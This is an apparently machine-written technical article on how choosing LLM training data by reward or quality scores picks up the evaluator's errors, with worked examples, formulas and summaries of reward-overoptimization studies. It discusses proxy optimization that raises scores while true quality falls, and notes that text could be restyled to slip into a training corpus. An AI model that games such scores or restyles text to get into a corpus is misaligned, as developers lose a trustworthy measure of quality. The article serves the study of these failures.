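# Overfitting to the evaluator when training data are chosen by a reward score

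## How training data are chosen by a score

A large language model learns from examples of text, and the choice of examples strongly affects what the model can do and how it fails. Developers start with far more text than they want to use. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds around 250 billion pages, which is too many for people to read. Developers therefore use a program to give each page, answer or pair of answers a score meant to represent its quality, and then apply a rule to the scores to choose the training data. The rule is called a *curation policy*, and whatever produces the score is called the *evaluator*.

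Developers then need to check whether the policy worked, and they often use the same evaluator or one built in much the same way. The evaluator makes mistakes, which can affect both the chosen data and the reported improvement. A team that compares many policies on one limited set of test items will also eventually find a policy that does well on them by chance. People call both problems overfitting, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

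### From a score to a training set

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every selection method as a utility function, which assigns each data point a real number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to set how many times the data point appears in training. A count of zero removes the data point, and a count above one repeats it. Three selection mechanisms are common.

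The simplest method keeps the top-scoring examples and drops the rest. It suits fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on a smaller set of example answers. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system that suggests queries to the users of a chat assistant. For each conversation, the developers' model wrote 50 candidate suggestions. A reward model (a model trained to score responses) ranked them, and the developers then removed duplicates and fine-tuned on the best three.

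Weighting by score is gentler, because a middling example can stay in at a low weight. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its use in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict bulk text. The developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, split each topic into twenty quality bands, and used a curve to set how often each band appeared in training. One example curve discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The developers got better results from several copies of the top 5% and single copies of the next-best pages than from one copy of every page above a cutoff. With a cutoff, a set of 250 billion tokens (word fragments) drawn from a pool of a trillion would be one copy of the best quarter.

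A threshold removes every example that falls on the wrong side of a fixed score, without ranking the examples. In preference data, where each example is a pair of answers with one marked as better, the threshold can apply to the worse answer. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that rejects a pair when the worse answer scores too high, because the pair then offers too little contrast to learn from. If the better answer scores too low, the toolkit has a language model rewrite it along its weakest dimension and puts the result through the same check, so the evaluator influences the text of the training data as well as its selection.

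A small change in a score threshold can greatly change how much data is kept. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that filtering web pages with a classifier for educational content kept 5.8% of documents at a threshold of 3 and 20.3% at a threshold of 2. Requiring documents to pass on several scores can reduce the fraction further. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) kept only material above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. This rule would keep half the pool if the three scores always agreed and an eighth if they were independent. The fraction kept is the simplest measure of *selection pressure*, or how far selection moves the data away from the original pool.

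### Where the scores come from

A reward model learns from comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one; that someone may be a human annotator or, more cheaply, another language model, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, explain. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these choices to a hidden score. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

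$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by one and an 88% chance if they differ by two. Training adjusts the reward function $r$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) began as a 72-billion-parameter language model. Its developers added a linear layer that outputs one number and trained the model for a single pass over human preference pairs, because longer training brought no improvement.

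The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the procedure amounts to logistic regression on those differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Ranking 50 answers to the same prompt therefore uses reward differences that the training loss constrains, but applying a single threshold across many prompts also relies on an offset between prompts that the loss does not determine.

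Large reward models take too much compute to run over a web crawl, so pretraining teams score documents with a small model called a *quality classifier*. The classifier also needs labels, which can come from a reference collection treated as good or from a larger model's grades. Olmo 3's classifier took its positive examples from instruction data, chat logs and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and its negative examples from general web text, so its score measures how closely a document resembles the positive examples. For the German model in *From Data to Device* (2026), a 24-billion-parameter language model graded a subset of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a linear regression on numerical summaries of the text extended those grades to the whole corpus.

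The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process with more steps, which the company Reflection used for its Beam model. Staff picked a small set of tricky pages whose quality was clear to a person, then wrote a prompt with which a strong language model could tell good pages from bad. The model's labels matched the human ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model then labelled several hundred thousand pages, and Reflection trained a small classifier on those labels. Each step imitates the one before it and can add errors of its own. Classifiers also differ in which pages they score highly. On the tricky pages, Reflection's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 91% of the time, while two widely used public classifiers did so 65% and 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reflection chose those pages to expose failures, so these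 figures are weak evidence of how the classifiers perform on ordinary web text.

The strong model in that chain is an *LLM judge*, a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists pointwise, pairwise and listwise formats for judging. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a pointwise judge scores one answer from 1 to 10, and a pairwise judge compares two answers and returns A, B or a tie. A listwise judge ranks a whole set of answers, much as the judge in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) does before the developers fine-tune on the ranked answers.

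### Two loops

Scoring the pool is an inner loop in which a fixed evaluator scores each document. Reflection had 97 billion documents in its pool after removing exact copies. A document's score does not depend on how a trained model later performs.

The outer loop runs through training. A team or an automated agent applies a policy, trains a model on the resulting data, looks at the model's score and revises the policy. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, write the score of a policy $\pi$ as

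$$S(\pi) = \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{T}(M_0, \pi(\mathcal{D}))),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool, $\mathcal{T}$ a fixed training procedure that starts from model $M_0$, and $\mathcal{E}$ a fixed set of benchmarks. In one of their sessions a coding agent had to choose 10,000 examples out of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. Its first policy scored 33.06. Over nine further rounds it mostly shifted the proportions of the data sources, kept four of the changes, discarded five, and finished at 33.74. For comparison, ten random selections of the same size scored between 31.5 and 32.5, so the whole gain from revision was smaller than the spread among random draws.

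Human teams work in the same way, but more slowly. Olmo 3's developers assessed 25 data sources in 80 short training runs for the mathematics part of a later training stage, and tested the combined mixture in five major rounds. Automation shortens the cycle. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) uses PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a base model, an evaluation interface, one GPU and ten hours to build data, train and re-evaluate. Teams can also use the outer loop to choose the evaluator for the inner one. For example, Reflection compared quality classifiers mainly by training models on the data that each classifier scored highly.

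A *query* is any request for feedback from the evaluation set, typically the score of one trained model. Most queries in the outer loop are *adaptive*, meaning that earlier results influenced what the team tried next. Adaptive queries are riskier than queries fixed in advance.

### What a reported gain contains

Suppose the curated model beats a baseline by some number of points. Let $Q$ be a model's true quality, $E$ the score that the evaluator would give it on unlimited test items, and $\hat{E}$ the score on the finite set that the team used. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the curated model and the baseline,

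$$\Delta \hat{E} = \Delta Q + \Delta(E - Q) + \Delta(\hat{E} - E).$$

The terms on the right are real improvement, *systematic evaluator error* and *sampling luck*. Sampling luck arises because the test questions are a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats them as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions, which lets a statistician attach a standard error to a score.

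In an invented example, a team trains a baseline on a random sample of its pool and then tries 20 curation policies. An LLM judge marks every model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts as acceptable or not. It accepts 60% of the baseline's answers and 68% of the best curated model's, so the team reports a gain of 8 percentage points.

In this example, 60% of the baseline's answers are actually acceptable. The judge passes 90% of acceptable answers and 15% of unacceptable ones, so the baseline's expected score is 54 + 6 = 60%, which matches the true rate only because the judge's errors happen to cancel. Of the curated model's answers, 63% are acceptable. But the same judge filtered its training data, and its unacceptable answers have picked up the style that the judge scores highly, so the judge now passes 25% of them. The expected score is therefore 56.7 + 9.3, or about 66%. The last 2 points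 of the model's measured score come from chance in which prompts were used. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of such a score is about 1.5 points, so a 2-point excess is unremarkable, especially for the highest scorer among 20.

| | Baseline | Curated model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the 1,000 reused prompts | 60% | 68% | 8 |
| Judge's score on unlimited new prompts | 60% | 66% | 6 |
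| Truly acceptable answers | 60% | 63% | 3 |

The gain thus consists of 3 points of real improvement, 3 of systematic evaluator error and 2 of sampling luck. The systematic error comes from a change in the judge's leniency between the two models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the expected score from the judge's two error rates. If those rates had stayed the same for both models, the judge would have scored the curated model at about 62% and understated the gain.

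To measure how much of the gain is sampling luck, the team can use a *fresh set*, meaning items from the same distribution that played no part in any earlier decision. On 10,000 new prompts, the same judge would pass about 66% of the curated model's answers, give or take half a point, and the gain would shrink from 8 points to 6. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study this gap between a model's result on a reused validation set and its result on the whole population. The other 3 false points would remain, because the judge is as lenient towards the new answers as it was towards the old. To expose them, the team needs a different source of truth, such as careful human graders. A fresh set also can't distinguish a good policy from a lucky training run, so to check that, the team has to train again on the same policy with a new random seed.

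*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) models the error in comparing systems on judged benchmarks. Part of that error comes from particular judges favouring particular systems, and this part shrinks with more judges but not with more test items. Anand measured it on 350,000 judgments. When one current judge scored answers from 0 to 5 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reliability (the share of score variation that reflects differences between systems) could not exceed 0.798, however many questions were used. The limit varies with the design, and it reached 0.986 when judges compared answers in pairs. Anand's term captures only disagreement among judges, so it would not include an error that they all share.

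In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization in terms of training. An overfit model does well on the examples it has seen but worse on held-out examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the model improves on the proxy, the stand-in score that training raises, but the proxy doesn't exactly match the goal. Data curation can cause either failure. A team can overfit to an evaluation set without training any model on it, by choosing among policies according to their scores on that set.

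What a check can detect depends on whether its prompts, its grader, or both are new. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, used a single public reward model to score the candidate preference datasets, supply the reward during training, and grade answers to a separate set of prompts every five steps as an external diagnostic. A rising score on the separate prompts would be evidence that the model had not merely learned its training prompts, but because the grader was the same, it would not show whether the reward model was right about what makes an answer good.

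## How selection by a score picks up the evaluator's errors

An evaluator can be right on average about a whole pool of text and still overrate, on average, the part that a curation policy keeps. A document can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so the top of the ranking contains more than its share of overrated documents. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

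### Quality plus independent error

Let a document's score be $s = q + u$, where $q$ is its true quality and $u$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose that quality and error are independent across the pool and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_u$, and that the error has mean zero. The error varies randomly between documents, but a fixed classifier makes the same error each time it scores a given document, so scoring the pool twice would not remove it.

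A filter keeps the fraction $p$ of the pool with the highest scores. Let $z_p$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. Since $x\varphi(x)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(x)$, its integral above $z_p$ is $\varphi(z_p)$. Dividing by $p$ gives the average of a standard normal variable over its top fraction $p$, so the mean score rises by

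$$\Delta s = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}\,\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

Only part of this rise is quality. With normal variables, the expected quality of a document is a straight-line function of its score, and the slope is the covariance of $q$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance, which gives

$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}\,\Delta s.$$

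If quality and error have equal variances, keeping the top 10% by score raises the mean score by 2.48 standard deviations of quality and mean quality by 1.24. Keeping the top 1% raises them by 3.77 and 1.88. Half of each rise in score is error, which averages zero over the whole pool but 1.24 in the top 10%. A team that reported the rise in score as a rise in quality would overstate the improvement by a factor of two at any filter strength.

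Equivalently, $\Delta q = \rho\,\sigma_q\,\varphi(z_p)/p$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, here 0.71. A better evaluator raises $\rho$, and the gain in quality rises in proportion. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.64 to average quality but discards nine-tenths of the remaining data, while halving the standard deviation of the evaluator's error would add 0.33 without discarding any more. These are averages over the selected documents, and a model trained on them need not improve by the same amount, especially if the filter leaves too little text or too little variety.

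In this model, a stricter filter always gives better documents, because the slope is always positive and the factor $\varphi(z_p)/p$ grows as $p$ shrinks, but quality improves by less than the scores suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for reward models and draws the same conclusion. In the paper's experiments, however, true reward eventually fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must have failed.

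### Errors with heavy tails

One such assumption is that extreme errors are very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper proves that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean quality of the items a filter keeps returns to the pool average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, as a normal tail is, and quality has no upper limit, mean quality grows without bound.

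An invented example shows the effect at filter strengths a team might use. It keeps the equal-variance model but adds a parsing fault that raises the score of one page in a thousand by 10, regardless of the page's quality.

| Share of pool kept | Rise in quality without the fault | Rise in quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 0.2% | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.02 |

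Faulty pages make up 1% of what the mildest filter keeps, half when the filter keeps 0.2% of the pool, and nearly everything when it keeps 0.1%, where the mean score is about 10. Someone who read a few hundred random pages from the pool would probably never see the fault. Quality would start to recover under an even stricter filter, which would pick the better pages among the faulty ones because they all carry the same bonus. With a truly heavy-tailed error, quality does not recover, because there is always a rarer page with a larger bonus.

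A high correlation between score and quality across the pool gives little protection against selecting for the evaluator's errors. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.9 gives nine-tenths of the gain from a perfect evaluator, however strict the filter. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a power-law error can make score and quality negatively correlated among the highest-scoring examples. It estimates that, at a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

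To test whether a real reward model gives heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model of the time. The scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would push the score to an extreme. The best one was very improbable and its score was modest, so ordinary selection would raise the reward far more for the same change in the chat model's behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that Starling's scores are light-tailed. But light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models probably depend on quality.

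How the evaluator's errors depend on quality can matter more than how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. In one case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the largest errors fall on low-quality items. Quality then declines as selection tightens, and it declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for errors independent of quality.

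### Errors that sit at the top of the ranking

Reward models can learn a feature that correlates with quality in their training data and overvalue it elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even past the point where extra length helps. Very long answers are rare in the pool, so this error hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy, but they are common among the highest-scoring answers.

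*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The score is 60% quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality, and the rare output C has a lot of that feature.

| Output | Share of pool | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average quality in the pool is 0.743, and score and quality correlate at 0.88, so the evaluator would pass most validation tests. A filter that keeps the top 51% removes every B and raises average quality to 0.88. Stricter filters lower it, to 0.80 for the top 10%, 0.65 for the top 4%, and 0.40 for the top 2%, which consists entirely of C. The damage comes from a moderate error in the score of C, which ranks first, even though no score in this example is extreme.

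Training on comparisons can itself create errors that selection then picks up. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, no other comparison offsets the result, so a reward model that fits the data fully will push the third option's reward towards infinity, and selection will choose an option whose true reward is 0. In practice, short training keeps the reward finite, but the error can still be larger for kinds of answer that annotators saw less often. One remedy is to use pessimistic scores, which mark down options with little evidence.

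Whether mild selection is safe also depends on which outputs the evaluator scores wrongly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a case with five outputs under best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. When the scoring error affects two rare outputs, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as $n$ grows, then falls towards 0.10. When the largest error affects the most common output, true reward falls from the start. Khalaf and colleagues add two other patterns, in which true reward improves steadily or falls and then recovers. A team can't tell from a rising score which pattern its own project is following.

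### The cost of selection in KL divergence

The fraction kept describes a filter well but does not apply to best-of-$n$ or to weighting. To put all of them on one scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected distribution $P$ and the pool $P_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

The KL divergence from the pool is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged, as when documents are chosen at random. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring fraction $p$ of the pool makes every kept document $1/p$ times as likely as it was before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for every kept document, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. This is 2.30 nats when the filter keeps 10% of the pool and 4.61 nats when it keeps 1%.

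For best-of-$n$, let $v$ be a candidate's rank in the pool on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner's rank has density $nv^{n-1}$, and the average of its logarithm is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. For the best of 50 candidates, this formula gives a divergence of 2.93 nats, about the same as for a filter that keeps the top 5%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which papers had for years given as exact, is an upper bound. For example, if a model can give just two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The formula is accurate when $n$ samples are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is usual for long texts.

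Weighting each item by $\exp(s/\beta)$ shifts the pool smoothly towards high scores. A large $\beta$ leaves the pool almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. This rule maximizes the mean score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the original pool, so no other selection method gives a higher mean score at the same divergence. For normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, it raises the mean by $\sigma_s^2/\beta$, leaves the spread unchanged and produces a divergence of $\sigma_s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. The mean score therefore rises by $\sigma_s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At a divergence of 1.40 nats, the methods compare as follows.

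| Method | Setting | Rise in mean score, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep the top 24.6% | 1.28 |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n = 10$ | 1.54 |
| Weighting by $\exp(s/\beta)$ | $\beta = 0.6\,\sigma_s$ | 1.67 |

In the normal model, quality makes up the same share of any rise in score, so weighting is the most efficient method there. Outside that model, KL divergence is a poor guide to harm, because it measures how far selection moves the data but not in which direction. It still limits the damage if the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, since the average error can then change by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, as Wahi notes. But this bound reaches $M$, the largest change possible, at 2 nats, so it is uninformative for a filter that keeps less than about 13.5% of the pool.

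### The curves of Gao and colleagues

To observe overoptimization directly, a researcher needs the true quality of very many outputs, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues put a reward model with 6 billion parameters in the place of people and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial model, the gold score $R$ followed

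$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the weighting rule. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this curve's form from data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning does not hold near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

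The normal model explains the first term, because under weighting it predicts a quality gain of $\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is linear in $d$. Ordinary independent error lowers the slope but can't bend the line downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking the gold model's. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

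Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so the researchers advise against comparing the two methods by KL. The best-of-$n$ curve is also relevant to data selection, because fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ outputs trains a model to imitate the distribution that the curve describes.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the exact constants are now of historical interest. Their largest gap was the amount of preference data, for which the researchers found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

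$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2aM)\}},$$

where $a$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more selection cannot raise the ceiling and can only risk a loss. Ten times as many comparisons add just 2.3 nats to the useful budget. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true gain. For data curation this suggests that a team should set the strictness of selection by how much evidence its reward model has, and not by how much text it can afford to discard. Both studies treat a reward model as the truth, however, so neither captures the errors that a gold model would make about people.

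### Repeated rounds

Selection often happens more than once. A model generates data, an evaluator picks the best, the next model learns from the picks, and the cycle starts again. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. In each round someone sees $K$ outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward. The next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, an idealization of training. If $r_*$ is the highest reward within the first model's reach, then from round $t$ to round $t+1$

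$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The expected value of $e^r$ rises as long as the outputs differ in reward. It can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the increases must shrink to zero, and the variance with them. If the first model gives the top-scoring outputs any probability, the loop converges to only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

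The theorem applies to the reward used for selection, which may differ from quality. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^r$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds have the same effect as a single, stronger weighting by $\exp(s/\beta)$ with $\beta=1/t$. Applied to the three outputs in Gans's example, the loop would raise average quality from 0.743 to 0.86 by round 29, because B disappears first. C's probability would then grow relative to A's by about 2% a round. Average quality would fall below its starting level at round 121 and continue towards 0.40, even though the average score would rise in every round.

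Mixing in real data stabilizes the process. Suppose the loop starts from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data, and each round trains on $\lambda$ parts of curated output to one part of reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that expected reward stays above the reference level. They also prove that if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of options per choice, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\ln(1-\lambda(K-1))$. The condition holds when curated output makes up less than $1/K$ of the mixture. With four options per choice and a curated share of 20%, the limit is 1.39 nats after any number of rounds, the same KL divergence as filtering once and keeping a quarter of the pool.

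The researchers also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier's confidence in its top prediction as the reward. The reward did not specify a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

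## What filters and reward-based selection have been measured to change

Measuring an evaluator's errors requires either changing a text's score without changing its quality or assessing its quality independently of the score. Few studies of real filters do either. Most train a model on the selected data and report its benchmark results, which reflect both the evaluator's errors and the other effects of selection, such as a narrower range of topics.

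### Rewriting pages without changing the facts

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, nearly held quality fixed. They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a public web corpus, and had a 72-billion-parameter language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three public classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. One was used to build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the other two are from Nvidia.

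| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that scored 2 or lower before and passed a threshold of 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

A rise of 0.3 or 0.4 matters on this scale because so few pages reach 3. In a pool like OLMo 2's, letting through another 5% to 7% of pages would roughly double the intake. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average rise, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages, more than either of the other two classifiers. In a separate sample of 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose in every area.

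Some of the individual score changes are hard to defend. A customer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after rewriting added a heading and the phrase "the user". A page about teaching binary code already scored 4.17, and its score barely changed. Even without rewriting, web pages differ in style, so two pages with the same content can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that someone could restyle a text to get it into a training corpus.

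This experiment isolates the classifiers' response to presentation, but whether that response is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The classifiers learned from a language model's grades. The grading instructions for FineWeb-Edu call for lower scores for disorganized writing and award the fourth point partly for a clear and consistent style, so some of the rise is what the developers intended. The rewriting may also have made the pages easier for a model to learn from, but the researchers did not train a model to test this.

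Three students rated each of 100 documents by the same written criteria as the language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This comparison with human ratings measures evaluator error in the grades used to train the classifier. The average gap is probably smaller across the whole web. The researchers started with the documents whose classifier scores had changed most under rewriting, then sampled evenly across the language model's grades. High grades are rare on the web, so this sample contains far more of them than a random one would, and they are the most likely to be too high.

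### Better benchmark results from less similar data

Many quality classifiers learn from a reference set instead of from grades. The usual justification is that the reference set is too small to train on, so the classifier finds more text like it. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether the classifier does this. For each of five reference sets, they trained a classifier to tell the set from ordinary web text and kept the highest-scoring fraction of a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They then trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, each with enough text that no document had to repeat.

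With four of the five reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter tightened. The models' prediction loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose, whereas it should have kept falling if the filter worked by finding similar text. For OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, and KnowledgePile, a set of knowledge-heavy web pages, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

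The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. If it trains on equal numbers of reference and web documents and learns perfectly, its score for a document $x$ is

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

The score rises with the likelihood ratio $r$, so it ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than on the web. A kind of document that makes up most of the reference set can rank below one that is rare there but even rarer on the web.

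In a hypothetical example, the web is 90% junk, 9% text of type A and 1% text of type B, while the reference set is 80% A and 20% B. The ratio of a type's share of the reference set to its share of the web is about 9 for A and 20 for B, so the filter selects all the B text before any of the A text.

| Share of web kept | Junk | Type A | Type B | KL divergence of the reference set from the selection, in nats |
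|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.35 |
| 10% | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 2% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 1.1% | 0 | 9% | 91% | 1.44 |

The mild filter removes the junk and leaves something close to the reference set. After that, each tightening discards more of A, and the divergence grows without limit as the share kept approaches 1%. Prediction loss follows the same path, because a model that reproduced its training distribution exactly would have a loss on the reference set of

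$$H(P_{\text{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{selected}}),$$

where the entropy $H$ does not depend on the filter. A benchmark can still improve throughout if type B happens to be the text that helps with it.

Nait Saada and colleagues found evidence for this account by dividing KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top part and rose sharply on the bottom part, and the average loss across all ten was U-shaped. The top parts were also the closest to ARC-Easy. A strict filter thus discards the parts of the reference set that resemble ordinary web text, which the researchers argue tend to be the worse ones.

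Two further comparisons support them. Resampling the web to match the reference set gave better predictions of OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower benchmark accuracy. In the second comparison, the researchers used the top 20% of the corpus as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on this set, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier's score reached 53.8%.

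The exception among the five reference sets was openwebmath, a collection of 6.3 million mathematical web pages. With it, accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped when the filter became too strict. The drop resembles the falling part of the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but it is weak evidence of the same cause. The researchers attribute it to overly specialized selection. A classifier could identify every mathematical page correctly and still select poor training data for a model that must answer questions about plants and weather.

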